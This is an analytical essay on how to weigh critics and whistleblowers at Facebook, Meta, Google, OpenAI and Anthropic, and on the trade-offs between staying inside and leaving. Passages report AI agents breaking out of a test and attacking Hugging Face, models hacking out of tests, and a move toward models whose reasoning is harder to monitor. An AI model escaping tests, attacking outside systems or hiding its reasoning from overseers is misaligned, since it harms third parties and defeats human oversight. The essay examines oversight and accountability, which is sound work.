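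Whether these facts count against Haugen depends on which of her claims is in question. Someone who never met the top executives is a poor witness to why they made a decision, so Facebook had a point about her claim that they put profit before safety. She could try to infer their motives from what the company did, but so could an outsider with the same documents. Her rank was irrelevant to whether Facebook's researchers had written a particular slide about teenage girls, because she could produce the slide. The executive's comparison is consistent with this, since a reporter who has read a colleague's story can accurately report what is in it.

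Haugen got some help from Samidh Chakrabarti, a more senior colleague who had founded the civic integrity team and left the month before. Vice reports that he answered Facebook's statement by noting that he had worked there for over six years, managed numerous people and led many decision meetings with top executives. He found her views on regulation and research transparency entirely valid for debate. Calling her views valid for debate is weaker than calling her account correct, but it made it harder to claim that only a junior employee could think as she did.

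### Disputes about the facts

The most useful part of Facebook's response was a dispute over what its research showed, because outsiders could check some of it. The Wall Street Journal had quoted an internal slide saying that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Replying for the company in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Raychoudhury (2021) pointed out that the figure covered only girls who had told researchers they already had body image issues. Of those girls, 22% said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5% saw no effect. Facebook later released two sets of the slides with its own notes.

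Outside reporting partly supported Facebook. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the body image figure came from 150 respondents out of a few thousand, and that Facebook had not designed the research to be nationally representative. Even a random sample of 150 could be wrong by seven or eight percentage points. Facebook also had a reasonable objection to another figure. The Journal reported that 13% of British teenagers who had suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram, and Raychoudhury answered that this was about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed. The two figures are consistent, but a reader who saw only the first could easily overestimate how many teenagers were affected.

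Other parts of her rebuttal were weaker. She complained that the Journal had not made clear that the figure of one in three covered only girls with body image issues, but the passage she quoted described research about "teen girls who experience the issues". She stressed that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram had helped than harmed them, but this does not answer the finding on body image, the twelfth. Facebook's notes on the slides add that the method could not support causal claims about Instagram and mental health. If so, the survey also could not show that Instagram made teenagers feel better.

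The documents proved that Facebook had studied these harms and that its own staff had described them in strong terms, but neither the documents nor Haugen's testimony could prove that Instagram caused them. In her written *Statement of Frances Haugen*, she asked for outside researchers to have full access to the company's data, arguing that only Facebook could see how its systems worked. That access would have let others determine whether Instagram caused the harms.

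Reporters contradicted another of Facebook's factual replies. Haugen had said that the company removed some protections soon after the 2020 election. Nick Clegg, then a Facebook vice-president, answered that it had permanently stopped recommending political groups to users. *Facebook has been working hard to spin recent press around the company*, by Media Matters, an advocacy group critical of Facebook, cites two investigations by the news site The Markup, which found that Facebook had not followed through when it first promised to stop these recommendations. Outsiders can check a factual reply, so it is riskier for a company than a comment on how long the critic worked there.

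Meta faced legal trouble over young users for years. In August 2026, Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that a federal judge had approved a $17.1 billion settlement with 29 states over claims that Meta hid social media's harms to young people. The settlement does not show that Haugen was right, since a company may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

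### Old news

Wynn-Williams had been gone from Meta for almost eight years when her memoir appeared, and the company described the book as a mix of out-of-date and previously reported claims, along with false accusations about executives. A spokesperson responded to her account of Meta's efforts to enter China by telling Fortune (2025) that Facebook's past interest was no secret. The spokesperson said the company had dropped the ideas it explored, as Mark Zuckerberg announced in 2019, and did not currently operate its services in China.

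Wynn-Williams was mainly describing what executives had considered and told the authorities while she was there, and claims about past events do not go out of date. Meta's reply would be a better answer to a claim that it was about to launch in China. Calling a claim "previously reported" also does little to suggest that it is false. Her long absence mattered more for her conclusions about how Meta behaves now. If an account of a company's culture has a half-life of three years, it has about a one in six chance of still holding after eight.

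Her Senate testimony in April 2025 covered events from both before and after she left Meta. She said that she had seen executives decide to give the Chinese Communist Party access to user data and that she had documents to support this, according to The Hill's *Whistleblower tells senators that Meta undermined US security, interests*. TechSpot reports that she referred to internal papers in which the company pitched its services as a way to help China gain global influence. Such documents can be as persuasive in 2025 as in 2017. But she also said that Meta's AI model had contributed significantly to Chinese advances. She knew no more about this than anyone else who followed the news, because Meta did not release its Llama models until 2023, long after she left.

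Meta did answer some of her claims specifically. She said it had removed a Chinese dissident's account under pressure from Beijing. The company replied that the account had broken its rules by publishing people's passport numbers and home addresses, PBS reported. Someone with copies of the posts could check whether the account had broken the rules, but would need internal messages from the time to tell whether Facebook would have acted without the pressure.

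Google had made a similar charge in 2020, but about a paper. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, had written with several colleagues about the dangers of large language models, and her superiors told her to withdraw the paper. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed the email Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, sent to staff after she left. He wrote that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but ignored later research showing much greater efficiency, and that it left out recent work on reducing bias.

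Anyone can judge that complaint by reading the paper and the research it left out. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* quotes reporting that an academic who saw the paper after its submission found it "middle of the road". But missing references do not explain why Google ordered a withdrawal instead of asking for additions. Dean said that Google required two weeks for review but had received the paper only a day before its deadline. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it, and had heard nothing from them for two months except requests for updates. Both accounts could be true if the staff knew about the project but did not have the final draft. Google could have shown that it treated her like everyone else by publishing how often it had approved late papers and blocked papers over missing references.

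Dean and Gebru also disagreed about how she left. Dean wrote that she had set conditions for staying and that Google accepted her resignation when it could not meet them. Gebru said that Google had fired her. The Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020) reports that she quoted an email in which Google called part of a message she had sent to colleagues inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Google declined to comment and referred reporters to Dean's email, according to Fortune (2020). Nobody had to take Gebru's word that Google had blocked the paper, because Dean had confirmed it, and other scientists could judge the paper's quality themselves, but Google's motive was harder to prove.

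### Broken promises of confidentiality

A company may be right that a critic broke a contract without having answered the criticism. Facebook executives called Haugen's documents stolen but also disputed what the documents meant. Brown & Williamson sued Wigand for discussing his severance package and cut off his family's health benefits. It restored them only after he signed a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement.

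Meta has relied on this reply most heavily with Wynn-Williams, whose severance contract included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The day after her book came out, an arbitrator barred her from promoting it while Meta pursued its case. A Meta spokesman said the ruling affirmed that the "false and defamatory" book should never have been published. Her publisher answered that the order did not refer to the book's claims, MacLellan reported. If so, the order was evidence about what she had signed but not about whether the book was accurate.

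In some ways a breach makes a critic more believable. According to Senator Hawley's office, Wynn-Williams testified that Meta was seeking $50,000 for every criticism she made, even if it was true. Somebody who speaks despite such a penalty probably means what she says, although income from a bestseller may offset part of the cost. *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that she had accepted $780,000 when she made the agreement. A listener may hold it against her that she then broke it. That is a reason for some caution about claims that rest on her word alone, but not about a document she can produce.

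The order also stops her from answering questions. In June 2026 she sued to have it lifted, alleging that Meta's representatives went to her public appearances and photographed her. She also alleges that Meta objected even to her sitting silently on a festival panel because other speakers on it were critics of the company, according to *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (Ortutay, 2026). Meta answered that she was using the legal process to sell books and that her book was full of false claims. In September a judge ruled that she had waited too long to challenge the order in court, according to *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight* (Atkins, 2026). While the order stands, Meta can keep calling her account false but she risks a penalty if she defends it, so her silence does not show that she has no answer.

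### Partial agreement and new measures

OpenAI responded more mildly in two disputes with its own researchers. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns about risk. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record but agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The company also created an anonymous hotline for employees and said it was removing some of the more onerous terms from its agreements, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.

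This kind of reply gives no reason to doubt the critics, and OpenAI partly conceded their point by changing the agreements. The reply can still reduce the pressure on a company by giving journalists who ask about the letter a new measure to report. A hotline doesn't fully answer the complaint, because it lets employees warn managers and the signatories also wanted to warn people outside the company. Better evidence of change would be a former employee publishing a detailed criticism without OpenAI threatening her shares or suing her.

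The signatories had given OpenAI little to rebut. Platformer noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article. He said some staff thought that Microsoft had added an updated GPT-4 to its Bing search engine before testing it properly, which Microsoft denied at the time. The signatories wrote in the letter that their agreements forbade them to say more. That is a plausible explanation for the lack of detail, but people with nothing more to reveal could have given it too.

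The other dispute concerned OpenAI's economic research. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025 and told colleagues in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. The public learned of the message through WIRED's sources. According to eWeek's summary of the WIRED report, at least one other member of the team had left in recent months. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had publicly made a related complaint when he left in October 2024, saying it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him.

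After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but, as the leading company in AI, also had to take responsibility for outcomes. Windows Central's *OpenAI's track record on AI safety stinks* adds that he wanted the company to build solutions as well as raise problems. Kwon did not call Cunningham disgruntled or badly informed, and his response comes close to conceding part of the complaint. A research team that has to consider the consequences for the company will probably choose different topics from one that does not, even if nobody orders it to hide a result.

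An OpenAI spokesman publicly denied that the company suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist. Even if the work has expanded, that doesn't answer Cunningham's charge, because a larger team could publish more papers and still leave out unwelcome findings. Outsiders can count the favourable and unfavourable results OpenAI publishes, but they cannot see the studies it turned down. OpenAI could rebut the charge by publishing a list of the studies its economists proposed, with the decision on each and the reason for it. Cunningham's message shows that one economist on the team saw a conflict, but without drafts or review comments, readers would have to take his word for how far it changed the research.

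### How courts discount former employees

American courts have had to decide how much to trust former employees when shareholders sue a company for fraud. Shareholders must set out detailed facts before they can demand the company's documents, so they often rely on former employees who want to stay anonymous. Because the judges have no stake in the company's reputation, their rules are a useful comparison with companies' own replies.

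In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), shareholders accused the clothing chain AnnTaylor of overstating the value of old inventory. The federal appeals court in New York held that the shareholders did not have to name their sources if other facts, such as documents, sufficiently supported the claim. If they relied on the sources instead, they had to describe them in enough detail to make it probable that a person in that position would have the information. In practice, courts therefore ask what job the witness held, when, and how the witness learned the information.

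The federal appeals court in Chicago was stricter in *Higginbotham v. Baxter* (2007), a case about fraud at the Brazilian subsidiary of a medical products company. The Supreme Court had just told judges to weigh evidence of fraud against innocent explanations. The Chicago court said it could not do this properly with anonymous witnesses, who might have a grudge or be lying, so judges must discount their allegations, usually steeply. The next year, in a case against the telecommunications company Tellabs, the same court gave more weight to many unnamed sources because their jobs would have given them first-hand knowledge.

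These rulings decide only whether a lawsuit can go ahead, not whether the accusation is true. They also concern anonymous witnesses, whereas a researcher who resigns in protest gives her name, so listeners can look into her motives and record. But the courts' questions about job, dates and source of knowledge still apply to her, and the answers may differ for each claim she makes. Haugen could say exactly how she knew what was in Facebook's research, but could say much less about what its executives were thinking. Kokotajlo's complaint about Bing would have done badly on these questions, because he had worked on governance at OpenAI, the alleged lapse was at Microsoft, and he reported only that some employees believed it had happened. He could have strengthened the complaint by saying which team those employees worked on, when they learned of the release and whether they had seen the test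 records themselves.

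## What dissent from inside preserves and what it costs

A researcher who objects but keeps her job can still check her facts by reading the test records and asking whoever ran the test, and she can find out later whether anyone has fixed the problem. She usually gives up a public audience, since most internal objections reach only a few managers. She may still lose her job, as three safety researchers at OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026.

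### The path of an internal objection

Outsiders can follow very few internal warnings from start to finish. One came from two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives months before the company's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprinted New York Times report, executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security followed.

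The executives could have delayed the tests or put more people on monitoring, but they kept to the schedule. The exchange left a dated record of both the warning and the answer, and the Times read the messages, so nobody has to rely on the employees' memory of them. But outsiders learned of the emails only after the attack. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats complained in October that OpenAI's reply to an earlier congressional letter, sent on 31 August, had not mentioned the warnings.

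The emails show that executives knew of the worry and put the release date first, but not that better monitoring would have stopped the attack. After an accident, reporters look for people who predicted it, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other warnings its staff sent that spring about dangers that never materialized. A manager who received all the warnings could judge how reliable they usually were. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

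An objection to a research plan can involve more people. In the summer of 2026, some AI company staff were discussing models that would reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. The written steps, called the chain of thought, let people see how a model came to do something, and OpenAI's researchers had used them to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid the change. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes how Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted a link to the draft in an internal chat channel. Its two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he said he discussed with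 a board member and a senior executive.

Colleagues in a chat channel can improve an argument or add their names to it. A chief scientist can change the research plan. A single director can ask executives awkward questions but can't order anything without the rest of the board. The chat messages and drafts left a written record, but the conversation with the director may not have. The public learned about all of this only because OpenAI fired Balesni and he then talked to reporters.

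Reaching the board does not guarantee action either. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people who said staff had been raising security concerns with leaders and directors since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In August 2026, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, according to one of the newspaper's sources. The years of complaints may have helped him know what to fix, but the timing suggests that the July attack did more to persuade the company.

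An old memo can also reach outsiders through a court or regulator, without a leak. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in September and sued the company on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI had handed over little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages to outsiders. OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If a judge orders the company to produce its internal emails, a warning that managers ignored in spring could become public evidence.

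### Refusing a task

A researcher who refuses a task keeps her job but may no longer see what happens on the project. Suppose her manager asks her to sign a test report she thinks is misleading. The manager can change the report, persuade her to sign or ask somebody else to. If somebody else signs, that person's signature may be the only trace of her objection. Refusing can show that she is serious, particularly if she loses a promotion over it, but she also needs to write down what is wrong with the report for others to know.

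Managers learn more when several people separately refuse to sign a report. One refusal may have more to do with the person than with the report. If four people in turn decline, each without knowing about the others, the manager has good reason to reread the report.

Her knowledge of the project she left then goes out of date much as a former employee's would. But she can still use the newest internal models, go to staff meetings and have lunch with the people who took over her work, so she has more chances to find out what has changed.

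How much a researcher loses by refusing a project depends on how freely the company shares information among its staff. The Indian Express reports that at OpenAI, anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects. Someone who refused to work on a project could therefore probably have kept reading about it. The people who warned about security wanted the company to close off this access. If it does, both foreign spies and employees who refuse a project will learn less.

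Some safety researchers join a lab on the understanding that they will not work on making models more capable. Critics of the labs reply that the company can still use safety research to sell its next model. The arrangement also makes these researchers' testimony less valuable, because they see less of the work that worries them most.

### The case for staying

The first argument for staying is access. A researcher inside a company can test models that nobody outside has seen, with more computing power than most universities can offer, and can talk to the people who built them. If she keeps doing the same work, her knowledge also stays current, whereas a former employee's would mostly be out of date within a year.

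She can also try again. If each memo had an independent 10% chance of changing a decision, six memos would give her a 47% chance of changing at least one. Real memos are not independent, because the same executives read them with the same release date in mind. Resending an old memo after an incident may work better than sending six in a row.

Colleagues may ask a researcher who stays for her opinion before they decide, which gives her some influence. If managers reject her advice, she also hears why. A former employee who sees the decision announced in public has to guess the reasons.

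In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, urges staff to object loudly inside their companies, and sometimes to quit and speak out. He thinks this pressure works partly because many people at the labs want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys. He asked Anthropic's employees to oppose a draft federal bill that the company had circulated privately and that would have made it very hard for the government to halt a dangerous training run. Anthropic has said it will rewrite part of the draft, but people outside the company had also attacked the bill fiercely, so it is hard to tell how much its staff influenced that decision.

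Many employees who stay prefer to be less public than this. A researcher who embarrasses her company in an interview may lose some of her managers' trust and permission to give another interview, and a well-argued memo might have changed more minds. Keeping her criticism internal is a reasonable choice if she wants influence inside the company, but it can mislead the public. If she talks cheerfully on a podcast about her alignment research and leaves out that she thinks the race between labs is reckless, listeners may conclude that the experts are calm. Lawmakers can't distinguish her silent disagreement from approval, and they may be reassured that worried people still work at a lab. A company-approved interview is best treated as a partial account of what the speaker thinks.

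### Rank, timing and proof

People who advise against lab jobs doubt that someone who stays will be able to sound the alarm when it matters. Labs worry about leaks, so they share their most sensitive information only with senior staff, and they will probably restrict it further as the stakes rise. A new recruit is unlikely to learn more than worried employees already know.

This objection is strong for training plans and model designs. Even Anthropic's agreement to give METR "employee-like access" excludes model architectures, according to Hindustan Times. The objection is weaker for safeguards and incidents, because the first person to notice a model misbehaving may be whoever was reading the logs that day. Haugen did not need a senior position at Facebook to find the slides on teenage girls.

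Choosing when to speak out is harder. An employee who takes secrets to the press or a regulator can probably do so only once. Even where the law stops her employer from firing her, managers can move her away from sensitive work. This gives her a reason to wait, since she may have better evidence next month. But she may wait until a warning is too late to help, especially if things get worse gradually.

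This applies to leaks, not to memos, which a researcher can send as often as she likes, or to open criticism at a company that tolerates it. But she may lose her access before she decides to use it. OpenAI fired the three researchers on a single afternoon, and a guard took one researcher's badge and walked him out. Anyone there who was saving a warning for later could have lost the records behind it in the same way.

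Finally, a warning has to be clear to outsiders. Evidence that alarms a specialist may look like a technical detail to a senator. Balesni can describe his worry simply, as AI systems getting much better at "thinking inside their heads". But to prove that a company is building such a system, he would have to reveal its design, one of the secrets the company guards most closely and has the clearest legal right to protect.

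An insider can sometimes leave the public case to someone else. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave METR limited access to investigate, and METR's report in late August showed the scale of the incident to people who would never have read the logs. An employee who knows which records matter can help an outside investigator a great deal without publishing anything. But she needs permission to talk to the investigator, and a dispute at OpenAI centred on who had it.

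### Officials who think they are needed

Hirschman was suspicious of officials who stay in a government they disagree with. Wechsler (2013), in *Albert Hirschman's Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, applies Hirschman's book to local government and highlights two of his warnings. Officials often tell themselves that things would be worse if they left, which Hirschman thought was usually an excuse invented afterwards for opportunism. He also warned that officials feel more indispensable as things get worse.

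A lab researcher who reasons like this can never find a reason to leave, because she will conclude that her presence is helping if the company improves and that the company needs her more if it gets worse. It would be useful to ask her what would make her resign, and whether she wrote the answer down before anything happened. Hirschman did allow that staying can serve an important purpose when the official speaks out at the decisive moment, but nobody can know in advance whether she will.

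He also warned about what he called the "official dissenter", a team member whose accepted role is to disagree. The others can then say they considered the opposing view. In return for being heard, the dissenter keeps the argument secret, and so gives up the threat to resign in protest and make it public.

A dissenter who objects to almost every launch gives her managers less information with each objection. If she objects to 95% of dangerous launches and 90% of safe ones, her objection has a likelihood ratio of barely more than 1, and managers would be right to take little notice. A colleague who objects to 40% of dangerous launches and 5% of safe ones has a ratio of 8, meaning he is eight times as likely to object to a dangerous launch as to a safe one. A dissenter has to be willing to say when a launch looks fine if she wants her objections to stay informative.

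A company that allows argument has not necessarily neutralized its critics. OpenAI's research leaders have said that debates about safety happen there every day and are often "spirited and highly critical". That could be true of a company where critics change decisions or one where everybody expects them to lose. A list of decisions that OpenAI changed after an objection would help show which kind of company it is.

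OpenAI's leaders said they agreed with their critics about monitoring models. Pachocki, the chief scientist, said he wanted to prevent a race towards AI that nobody can monitor. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its own documentation describes as harder to monitor, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece Koch wrote with two co-authors (2026). All three support AI whistleblowers and are not neutral, but readers can check the dates and the documentation. OpenAI might answer that it has put a lot of money and work into monitoring and published much of the results. Even so, the dissenters did not get a different launch, though the chief scientist had agreed with them about monitoring.

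A dissenter whose managers tolerate her can still threaten to resign unless they believe she will never do it. If she has savings and another job offer, she may keep that threat for years without mentioning it. But the threat is weaker than it looks, because the company can fire her first.

### Criticising the company in public while employed

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the two colleagues who publicly agreed with him were fairly senior. Evan Hubinger leads the company's alignment science work and Samuel Marks leads its Cognitive Oversight team. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes both. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people)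 and is not clearly on track to find one. Marks, who said he was writing in a personal capacity, thought researchers could only nudge AI towards better behaviour. He also said that more senior employees are more concerned.

Hubinger didn't need inside access to arrive at his 10% estimate, and it is close to what outsiders were already saying. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Hubinger's statement about the missing plan is more informative, since the head of alignment science would very probably know if a plan existed. Unlike someone who has left, he can check again in December and repeat the statement or withdraw it. Marks's remark about senior staff also depends on inside access, but he gave no count, so listeners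 have only his impression.

Anthropic's tolerance makes the posts weaker evidence than a resignation would be of how strongly an employee believes what he writes. Wiblin mentions that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, so an employee who says something similar is not taking much of a risk.

But tolerance also makes silence informative. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 2% of well-placed employees at a strict company would say publicly that there was no safety plan if that were true, and 0.2% would if it were false. At a tolerant company, the figures might be 30% and 6%. One such statement is then 10 times as likely if the claim is true at the strict company, but only 5 times as likely at the tolerant one. A well-placed employee's silence is barely evidence at the strict company, because almost nobody speaks there anyway.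 At the tolerant company, it should lower a listener's belief that there is no plan from 50% to about 43%. So at a company like Anthropic, it matters how many people in Hubinger's position have said the same thing and how many have said that he is wrong.

Anthropic's tolerance probably has limits that neither man tested. Both wrote about the general danger and the state of the science. Marks mentioned that models from several developers had hacked their way out of tests, but that was already public. Neither accused Anthropic of skipping a particular test or described a flaw in its monitoring, so the company's tolerance of their posts is poor evidence of how it would treat a post that did.

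Money also affects what employees say and how believable it is. Nolan reports that Anthropic filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. If Hubinger and Marks own shares, as senior staff at such companies usually do, then admitting that the company has no plan goes against their own interest, which makes the admission more believable. A warning that AI could kill everyone is easier to dismiss as marketing, though neither post was likely to move the price much. Shares probably have more effect on what employees leave out, because someone about to become rich has a good reason to withhold criticism that would delay the sale, so employees likely think more is wrong than they admit.

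Anthropic presents itself as the lab most concerned with safety, so it attracts people who already fear AI, and their worry about AI in general is weak evidence that it is dangerous. Employees who think badly of Anthropic are more likely to leave, so those who remain should on average think better of it than an equally informed outsider would. Their doubts about the company therefore deserve extra weight.

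According to Nolan, over 1,300 people working at frontier labs signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, including senior researchers at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. They wanted tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Adding a name to a long list takes less courage than writing a post, and no company could easily punish so many people. The signatures are therefore poor evidence of sacrifice, but they may be better evidence of what ordinary staff think, because signing did not take unusual courage. The employees signed about two months before Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea of pacing.

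The 1,300 signatures shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence, because the signatories had read the same news and talked to each other, and some will have signed because a colleague they respect did. If the signatures were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of just 1.1, the first hundred alone would multiply a listener's odds by almost 14,000, which is more than any letter could do. The signatories were also asking for a policy rather than reporting something they had seen. The letter does make it hard to claim that only a few malcontents want to slow down. To learn more from it, one would need to know how many people at each company saw it and decided not to sign.

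### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on or around 1 October 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives that date, which is also the day the Wall Street Journal first reported the story. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang, a program manager, had signed a letter that summer calling for slower AI development.

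On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak within weeks. According to Hindustan Times, security staff called in the three, among others, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had been sending Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted app. About a week later the company called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

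OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote in a 9 October statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the inquiry had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described, and that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns. The company told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. A spokeswoman said that using Signal was against the rules but was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled.

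The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. The three also say OpenAI gave them different reasons and put none in writing. Korbak wrote in a post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings about the loss of monitoring. Balesni says he was told he talked too much to outside safety groups. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote in a joint letter that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had needed it for recruiting, had asked the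 company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and had recently opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

Their letter of 8 October went to OpenAI's directors and its internal safety committees. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying they acted "within the working norms of the time". Wiblin thought OpenAI's reasons for firing them were weak and probably a pretext, partly because it gave each person a different one at the same hour. Balesni himself has been less certain. He wrote in a post, reported in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, that part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people.

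Much of what looks suspicious here fits either account. A company that had finished a genuine leak inquiry might well fire everyone at once to stop them from warning each other, and three people can break three different rules. Lawyers often advise employers to put little in writing, whatever the reason for a firing. The timing doesn't help much either, because the people who talk most to outside safety groups are the most likely both to annoy managers with safety concerns and to come under suspicion after a leak.

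Other records would better show which of the two accounts is right. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and a written authorisation would show what it covered. Korbak says that disappearing messages are normal security practice in Silicon Valley. If other OpenAI staff who had never pressed the company on safety used them with outsiders and kept their jobs, that would count heavily against OpenAI's explanation. If OpenAI had also fired people with no history of dissent for the same thing, that would count in its favour. The messages could have resolved much of the dispute, but whichever of the three set them to disappear destroyed the best evidence of their own innocence.

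On the day of the first report, before OpenAI had named the three, Representative Greg Casar said it looked as if the company was "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams, a left-leaning news site. He led the letter of 29 October from twenty House Democrats, which Constantin describes. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, why that justified firing them, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They set a deadline of 13 November for answers to their 11 sets of questions. The lawmakers were requesting facts and had not established that the three were fired for whistleblowing.

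The claims in California's lawsuit are also unproven, since no court has tested them yet, and they don't concern the dismissals. In AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blames the attack on a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI answered that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major lab has found.

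Whichever account is right, the dismissals changed what outsiders can learn from people still at OpenAI. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He is an interested party, and OpenAI says it encourages both. But fear can keep employees quiet even if it is unfounded, and some will also remember Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in 2024 over an alleged leak that he disputed. If more employees now keep quiet to be safe, outsiders can infer less from their silence about whether anything is wrong.

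### Talking to outside assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to put their staff inside the company as assessors. This could let a worried employee talk to someone independent without leaking or resigning. Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think the programme falls well short of that, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

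Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to freely. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

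Apollo also faces limits on what it can publish. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This has some merit, because a published finding will not rest on one person's word, but it also lets OpenAI hold back a true statement that only its own records could prove. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, which would at least let readers know that something is missing.

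Under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, by contrast, employees should share information with METR unless it falls into an excluded category, such as model architectures. An Anthropic employee who thinks nobody is watching a model properly could presumably tell METR. An OpenAI employee with the same worry who is not on Apollo's list could not discuss it with Apollo in any detail until the company knew about the conversation.

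## Evidence from government, boardrooms and employee surveys

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of AI researchers who left in protest with colleagues who shared their worries and stayed. Such a study would pair people who did similar work, record each specific claim they made and when, and check years later which claims were true and whom managers and lawmakers had believed. The closest evidence comes from governments, company boards, employee reviews and the wartime atomic bomb project. Most of it measures whether objectors kept their careers or changed a decision, and those outcomes are only loosely related to how much anyone learned from them.

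One small study, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), records when whistleblowers spoke in 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, picked at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they accused, and most of these insiders (at least 77%) made their report while they still had the job. Half of the 30 went first to somebody inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to somebody outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation.

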